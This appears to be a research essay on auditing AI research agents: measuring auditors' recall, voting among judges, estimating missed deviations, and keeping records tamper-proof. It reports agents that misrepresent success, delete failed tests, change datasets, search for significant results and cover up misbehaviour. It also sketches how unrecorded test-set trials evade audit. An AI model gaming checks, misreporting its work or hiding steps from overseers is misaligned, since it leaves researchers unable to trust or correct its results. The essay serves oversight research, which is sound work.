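It isn't clear which row describes real agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that the tests were converted. These sessions were ordinary software jobs, and the 2% covers only severe cases. The two research systems that Luo and colleagues tested changed the dataset in 7 of 40 runs, or 17.5%, which is close to the middle row.

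When sabotage is very rare, a weak auditor's flags are almost worthless. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* gives the example of a laboratory where 1% of experiments contain sabotage. At the detection and false-alarm rates the study measured, only about 1.6% of flagged experiments would be sabotaged, hardly more than the 1% expected in a random sample.

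A false positive rate measured on a few dozen runs can also be misleading. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, the reviewers raised no false alarms on the 38 controls that remained after excluding two with real hacks. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate still reaches 9.1%, which would mean up to 73 false alarms among 800 faithful runs.

A monitor might flag an honest failure as cheating, so using only successful runs as controls could understate its false-alarm rate. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore measures false alarms on honest failures and honest successes separately.

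### What voting does

Voting works differently when each judge misses most deviations. Take five independent judges, each of which flags 40% of deviating runs and 10% of faithful ones:

| Rule | Deviating runs flagged | Faithful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 40% | 10% |
| At least one of five | 92% | 41% |
| At least two of five | 66% | 8% |
| At least three of five (a majority) | 32% | 1% |

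The majority vote catches fewer deviations than a single judge because each judge is more likely to miss a deviation than to catch it, and voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. Majority voting raises recall only if each judge catches more than half of the deviations. In a real case from Meng and colleagues' audit, two of five judges flagged a scrambled table, but the majority rule passed it.

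If one flag is enough to mark a run as deviating, the audit catches 92% of deviating runs but also flags 41% of faithful ones. With 200 deviating and 800 faithful runs, that is 184 catches and 328 false alarms. Requiring two flags is the best compromise here, with about 133 catches and 65 false alarms, because it catches more deviations than a single judge and raises fewer false alarms. Another threshold may be better for judges with different error rates, so the auditor should measure those rates before choosing the rule.

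All these figures assume that judges err independently, but real judges often miss the same deviations. Suppose half of the deviations are undetectable to every judge, and each judge catches 80% of the other half. Each judge's recall is still 40%, but counting any single flag now gives a recall of 50% instead of 92%, and adding judges will not raise it. The majority vote reaches 47%, which is higher than before, but it can't exceed 50% either.

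Majority voting also protects less against false alarms when judges make the same mistakes. If all five judges wrongly flag the same 10% of faithful runs, the majority vote flags 10% of them too, compared with about 1% if the judges' mistakes were independent.

Judges who see each other's verdicts are even less independent. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor reviewed the work of a chain of AI agents and was told that reporting no defect could be correct. When nothing was wrong but an earlier agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor still blamed someone in 62.6% of cases. It blamed someone in only 40.4% of cases with a real defect. Each judge should therefore give a verdict before seeing the others.

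### Estimating misses without an answer key

A laboratory that audits its own agents can estimate how many deviations its auditor missed by planting deviations or by comparing the findings of two auditors.

#### Planted deviations

In the first method, the laboratory takes carefully checked runs, plants a known deviation in some of them, and mixes them with ordinary runs. The share of planted deviations that the auditor flags is an estimate of its recall.

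*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tests a detector for agents that reach an answer without doing the work, for instance by reporting a number that matches the correct answer but appears in no output from their code. The researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 cases in which nothing in the run had produced the number, and only 2 of the 45 in which code in the run had written it. The second group makes the test much more informative, because a detector that reacted to any inserted number would have flagged both groups.

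With only 38 planted cases, a recall of 95% has a confidence interval of roughly 83% to 99%. For two of the models, the researchers also read every run the detector flagged, and all 63 flags were correct. Reading flagged runs measures precision but not how many deviations the detector misses, so the planted cases are necessary.

Runs without a verdict can add more uncertainty than the detector's errors do. The detector flagged the agent running on Gemini for skipping the work in 25.8% of its runs, but many runs had no verdict. If the agent had skipped the work in all of those too, the figure would be 54.6%.

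A laboratory can make its planted cases more realistic by creating them during a run instead of editing the finished files. For example, it could tell an agent to train on a tenth of the data and not mention it. The code, logs and results would then be consistent, as they are when an agent uses less data without being told to. METR's collection likewise includes transcripts of agents that misbehaved because a prompt told them to.

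Planted cases are better for choosing between auditors than for estimating how many natural deviations an auditor will miss. Across the 22 models in SCICOQA, recall on synthetic discrepancies correlated strongly with recall on real ones (0.94), but most models had higher recall on the synthetic set. An auditor will therefore probably miss a larger share of natural deviations than of planted ones.

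#### Capture-recapture

The second method comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate animal populations. Two auditors examine the same runs separately. Suppose auditor A finds 30 real deviations, auditor B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists.

B found 18 of A's 30 deviations, or 60%. If B's recall is also 60% for the deviations that A missed, B's 24 finds are 60% of the total, and the total is 40:

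total ≈ (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the auditors found 36 different deviations (30 + 24 − 18) out of an estimated 40, so both missed about four. A's estimated recall is 75% and B's is 60%. The true total could be anywhere from 36 to about 45 due to chance alone.

The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find a deviation whether or not A found it. If both auditors tend to miss the same deviations, the estimate will be too low. For example, if there were 20 more deviations that neither auditor could see, the two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60.

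If the auditors look for different things, their findings overlap little and the estimate is too high instead of too low. For example, a program that compares settings and a language model that reads code for changes of method may find few of the same deviations even if both work well. It is therefore better to make separate estimates for settings and for methods.

Someone also has to remove the false alarms before using the formula. If each auditor also listed six false alarms that the other did not, the formula would give 36 × 30 ÷ 18 = 60 deviations instead of 40.

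The figures in SCICOQA allow a rough estimate of this kind, with the people who reported the real discrepancies as one auditor and a language model as the other. GPT-5 found 66 confirmed discrepancies in the 20 papers that Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined closely. Across all the papers, it found 41.3% of the discrepancies that people had reported. If it also found 41.3% of all the discrepancies in the 20 papers, they contain about 66 ÷ 0.413 ≈ 160. The same calculation gives a total of about 136 using Gemini 2.5 Pro's results and 170 using GPT-OSS 20B's.

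Baumgärtner and Gurevych list 129 discrepancies for these papers, so between 7 and 41 would remain undiscovered. GPT-5's recall would then be about 41%, compared with 51% if the list were complete. People and language models probably overlook fewer of the same discrepancies than two language models do, so this is a good pairing. But both may overlook the subtlest discrepancies, in which case even the upper estimate of 170 is too low.

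## Which deviations can no comparison of plan and record reveal?

An auditor can miss a deviation because it misjudges the evidence or because there is no evidence to judge. A better model or another round of votes may correct a misjudgment, but neither can supply missing evidence.

Take an invented laboratory whose agents deviate 1,000 times. Suppose 70% of the deviations touch a field in the plan, the logs record 90% of those, and the auditor catches 80% of what it sees. It then finds about half:

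0.70 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.504

| What happens to the deviation | Number |
|---|---|
| No field in the plan covers it | 300 |
| A field covers it, but the logs don't record it | 70 |
| The auditor has both records and misses it | 126 |
| The auditor catches it | 504 |

Even a perfect auditor would find only 630 deviations, which is coverage of 63%, measured here over the deviations that occurred rather than all that could occur. Extending the plan to cover 85% of deviations (612 found) would help the laboratory about as much as raising the auditor's recall to 95% (about 600 found).

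CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports a rough real counterpart to the second factor. It gives an October 2026 estimate that OpenAI's monitoring system could examine between 75% and 94% of the traffic from the company's internal agents, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. If those values replaced 90%, the auditor would find 42% to 53% of the deviations. This is only an illustration, because a share of traffic isn't a share of deviations. The first factor is harder to estimate, because someone would have to list an agent's deviations without starting from the plan's fields.

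### Choices the plan leaves open

A contract might fix the dataset, the model and the number of steps but include no rule for excluding failed or unusual runs. An agent that drops two of ten runs after seeing their scores violates none of the contract's fields, but the researcher who wrote the plan would probably object. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* lists many such choices, including the examples placed in a model's prompt, the number of responses per condition, and how to average across runs.

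Choices that a plan leaves open can greatly affect the result. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A valid test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the low end and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Asking for a compelling finding encourages agents to search for one, so the rates would probably be lower for a narrower task. An auditor who compared the analysis with the request would find no discrepancy, because the request didn't specify an analysis.

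The obvious reply is to specify everything. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that this would remove the problem, but they point out that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. They propose replaying the agent instead:

1. Run the agent's chosen analysis on many subsamples of the data, and note where its p-value looks favorable compared with the original. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect.)
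2. Reset the agent, give it the same prompt with each subsample, and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.
3. Divide the share of favorable subsamples on which it does so by the share of all subsamples on which it does so. The result is the selection multiplier, λ.

If λ is 1, the choice didn't depend on how good the result looked. If it is larger, the reported p-value is too small. When there is no effect, a valid p-value falls at or below *p* with probability *p*, so Bayes' rule gives:

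P(p-value ≤ *p*, given that the agent chose the analysis) = λ × *p*

If an agent chooses its analysis on 60% of the favorable subsamples and 30% of all subsamples, λ is 60/30 = 2, and the correction doubles a reported p-value of 0.03 to 0.06. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

The replays also show that an agent's assurances aren't enough. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis again 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its analysis when the result looked favorable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently kept to one specification.

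Replaying an agent many times takes a lot of compute, especially if each replay involves training a network. The method also assumes that the agent's behavior is stable and that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. It detects only choices that depend on the results, so an agent that always leaves out the same difficult examples would have a λ of 1, even though the researcher would want to know about the omission.

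### Same name, different content

A plan and a record can agree on a field even when both are wrong about the actual environment. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, describes a security test of an OpenAI model in an environment set up with an outside company, Irregular. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did. A fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. A plan that listed "internet access: none" and the target's name would have matched the declared configuration on both fields.

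The best way to check that a file is the one planned is to hash its content. But nobody can hash an internet connection, or a model that a company runs on its own servers and may update under the same name. The launch program has to test these directly. To check that a run has no internet access, for example, it could try to reach an outside address just before launch and cancel the run if it succeeds. This test would miss a connection that opened later.

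Comparing hashes also can't reveal that the agent registered the wrong file. Ding and colleagues point out that fixing a version of the data helps only if the agent commits the right data under the right identifier. If the agent prepares the training file and registers the hash itself, a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was registered.

Ding and colleagues describe a check that doesn't use the log. The method, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests a trained model for signs that a particular owner's data went into it. The auditor can set the rate of false detections but must already have a candidate dataset, so the method can't identify an unknown substitute dataset.

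A laboratory may learn only months after a run that the environment was faulty. The *SC Media* commentary recommends keeping a "receipt" for every run, recording the version, the configuration, who approved it and what had changed. The receipt wouldn't have exposed the open connection at the time, but it would show which other runs used the same setup. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems.

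### Steps outside the recorded system

In an August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues examine what each kind of record-keeping tool can verify when an agent runs the experiment. They point out that nothing forces anyone to compare an experiment tracker's entries with the report, so a discrepancy can go unnoticed in the log. This is a failure of practice, and a laboratory can fix it by refusing any report that hasn't gone through an automatic comparison.

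The survey makes a more serious argument, that no provenance graph can show that it is complete. Ding and colleagues consider these graphs the strongest of the tools they review, partly because an auditor can compare the graphs of two runs and find where they diverge. But a step outside the instrumented software, such as a manual edit, is not recorded in the graph. A run that included such a step can therefore have the same graph as a run that did not.

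Suppose a plan tells an agent to choose the learning rate on validation data and to use the test data once, at the end. The agent tries 40 learning rates in an unrecorded session, looks at the test score for each, and then launches one recorded run with the one that scored best. The record contains one run and one test score, and every setting matches the plan, so comparing the two cannot reveal that the agent chose the learning rate on test data.

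A graph can sometimes show that it is incomplete. If the agent edits a results file by hand, the next recorded step reads a file whose hash matches no recorded output, and a program can flag the mismatch. The 40 trials leave no such mismatch, because the agent carried over only a number from them, not a file.

Ding and colleagues' argument is a matter of logic and doesn't depend on the survey's counts, which they describe as directional. It leaves room for evidence of completeness from outside the graph, and the best source is usually the scheduler. The auditor assigns every hour of computing time to an item in the plan and looks at what remains. For the invented experiment, the accounts might look like this:

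| Item | Planned graphics-card hours | Hours in the scheduler's record |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, five runs | 20 | 20.5 |
| Baseline, five runs | 20 | 19.8 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2.1 |
| Failed jobs with a log entry | 0 | 3.4 |
| No item in the plan | 0 | 31.2 |

The hours in the last row are enough for 40 trials of about 47 minutes each. They don't prove that the trials happened, but the agent has to account for the time. The launch program should attach each job to an item before the job starts, because an agent that assigns the hours afterwards could spread them over the other rows.

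Reconciling compute use with the record can reveal unrecorded work only if the work is heavy and runs on metered machines. Forty ten-second trials would be too small to notice in the totals. Work on a rented machine or through another company's model wouldn't appear in the cluster's accounts, although it might appear on a bill. Extra work inside a planned job is visible only if the job takes noticeably longer than it should.

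Well-funded investigators can also lack complete records. METR studied a message board that OpenAI's agents had used in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *the agents used better integrity primitives than their…*, METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the board's activity. Its only evidence that the transcripts were unredacted was that OpenAI said so and that METR noticed no redactions.

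### Discarded runs

A report can mislead even when every run follows the plan exactly, if the agent reports only the best run. *Reading Between the Citations* (2026) ran the same comparison three times and obtained p-values of 0.070, 0.022 and 0.180 on one measure. Only the second is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper presented that run in the main text because it agreed best with the other two, and disclosed all three values in an appendix. Without the appendix, readers would have seen a significant result and not known that the other two runs failed to produce one.

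A false finding becomes likely when an agent makes many attempts. If a method has no effect and an agent tests it in 20 independent runs, the chance that at least one result is significant at the 5% level is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Luo and colleagues warn of the same problem when a research system tries many methods on the test data and reports only one that did well. If the logs omit the discarded runs, an auditor can only guess whether this happened.

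The remedy is to register every run. A program outside the agent's control numbers each run before it starts, and the report must account for every number. Unlike a list of expected runs, this also captures runs nobody planned. An agent could still try ten variants inside a single registered job, so the contract has to define what counts as a run.

Repeating a run and keeping the best result is often legitimate. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, finds that a few attempts are enough to select a good product, but ranking configurations takes tens of runs. An agent asked for the most accurate model it can make should keep the best of five, but it shouldn't report that model's score as the accuracy to expect from the method. The contract should state in advance whether the repeated runs are for selecting a product or ranking configurations.

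For cases where nobody registered the runs and the records are gone, *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) suggests, as future work, that agents could reanalyze the original data under other reasonable choices and compare the published conclusion with the whole range of results. This would show whether the published result is unusual among the alternatives, but not whether the original researcher or agent tried those alternatives and dropped them.

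### Faithful runs that cannot test the claim

An experiment can match its plan in every field and still be too small to show which method is better. Suppose the plan is to train a new method three times and a baseline three times. The new method is truly better by half a point of accuracy, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.8 points, larger than the effect. The experiment would show a significant difference only about 9% of the time, and the worse method would score higher about 27% of the time.

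An approximate formula gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

runs per method ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

Here the calculation gives 63 runs, consistent with the "tens of runs" in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. A program can do this calculation before the job starts and reject a plan with too few runs. It needs the smallest difference that would matter and an estimate, based on earlier runs, of how much results vary.

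More runs won't help if the experiment is the wrong size for the claim. In some of ABE-Ralph's replications, the published conclusion reversed when the agent trained on much less data. Repeating a small experiment makes its result more precise, but a human who knows the subject must still judge whether that result holds at full scale.

Such checks take a lot of expert effort. Rasheed and colleagues write that the independent evaluators of the AI Scientist spent about as much expert effort finding its failures as original research would have taken. Few laboratories can do that for every run, and a small sample may miss the problem. If 5% of runs cannot test their claims, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers should therefore spend more of their time on plans than on finished runs, since one plan may govern dozens of runs and correcting it takes no computing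 time. They would still need to read some finished runs, because they cannot learn from a plan what an agent later did outside it.

### Protecting the record itself

An agent that can write to its own records can make them unreliable. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) sets out METR's remedy, which is to secure the recording system. Developers who regard an AI system as a possible adversary should treat everything it produces, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted input, and should treat the systems that record and display this material as security-critical infrastructure.

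A research agent's log should be stored out of the agent's reach, and the recorder should run under an account the agent can't use. The launch program should not start a job without the recorder, and someone should get an alert if entries stop arriving. The display also matters, because a sound log is of little use if the display shows the reader something else.

Rein acknowledges that current AI systems still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehavior, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. This is somewhat reassuring, but we only know about the incidents somebody noticed, and those would have left plenty of evidence even if other agents had concealed their misbehavior well.

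Developers also have to test their defenses. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities. CNA reports that OpenAI has since said it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR hasn't evaluated that claim. A small laboratory that wrote its recorder quickly should expect it to have weaknesses too.

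Some useful records come from outside systems that the agent connects to. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the receiving system's log and treating what the agent reports about itself as a claim. The executive also criticizes US government guidance from October 2026 for naming four layers to monitor (model, surrounding software, host machine and network) but omitting the accounts and access tokens through which agents act. The executive has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but the advice suits experiments well. If each agent has its own credentials, the server that holds a dataset can record which agent downloaded which file, but not whether the agent then trained on it.

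A secure recorder protects the entries it receives, but it has no entries for a step it was never attached to, so the laboratory also needs records of the computing time used.

### Do strict contracts push deviations into the gaps?

If the contract forbids shrinking the dataset, an agent short of memory or time may save them in a way the contract doesn't mention, such as testing on fewer examples. The contract could then lead to deviations that the auditor can't see. No experiment has turned up that tests this directly, for example by giving agents strict and loose contracts for the same task.

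The nearest evidence comes from Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, which reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model "interpreting user instructions too permissively", which Transformer explains as treating whatever the user hasn't forbidden as allowed. In a simulation based on coding tasks from OpenAI's employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. An agent with this habit would use the gaps in any contract, but that doesn't show that a stricter contract would make it use them more. METR found that the model also broke explicit rules more often than any public model it had tested.

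Audit data could easily mislead on this question. Of the 1,000 deviations in the earlier example, 300 fell outside the plan's fields. If a strict contract prevents 500 of the other 700, the share outside the fields doubles from 30% to 60%, even though no agent has moved a deviation there. The auditor then finds only 29% of the remaining deviations, but it misses 356 instead of 496. The strict contract would leave more deviations hidden only if more than 140 of the 500 it prevented reappeared outside the fields.

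An experiment could settle whether strict contracts shift deviations outside the contract's fields. Researchers would randomly assign strict and loose contracts to the same tasks, have people read every run in full, and count the deviations outside the fields. If displacement occurs, runs under strict contracts would have more of these deviations, and these would also make up a larger share of all deviations.

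A contract can require the agent to log any choice the contract doesn't cover. The agent then can't excuse an unlogged change by saying that nobody had forbidden it. But an agent makes thousands of small choices in a long run, and a log of all of them would be too long for a person to read. If the agent logs only the choices it considers important, it again decides what the auditor sees.
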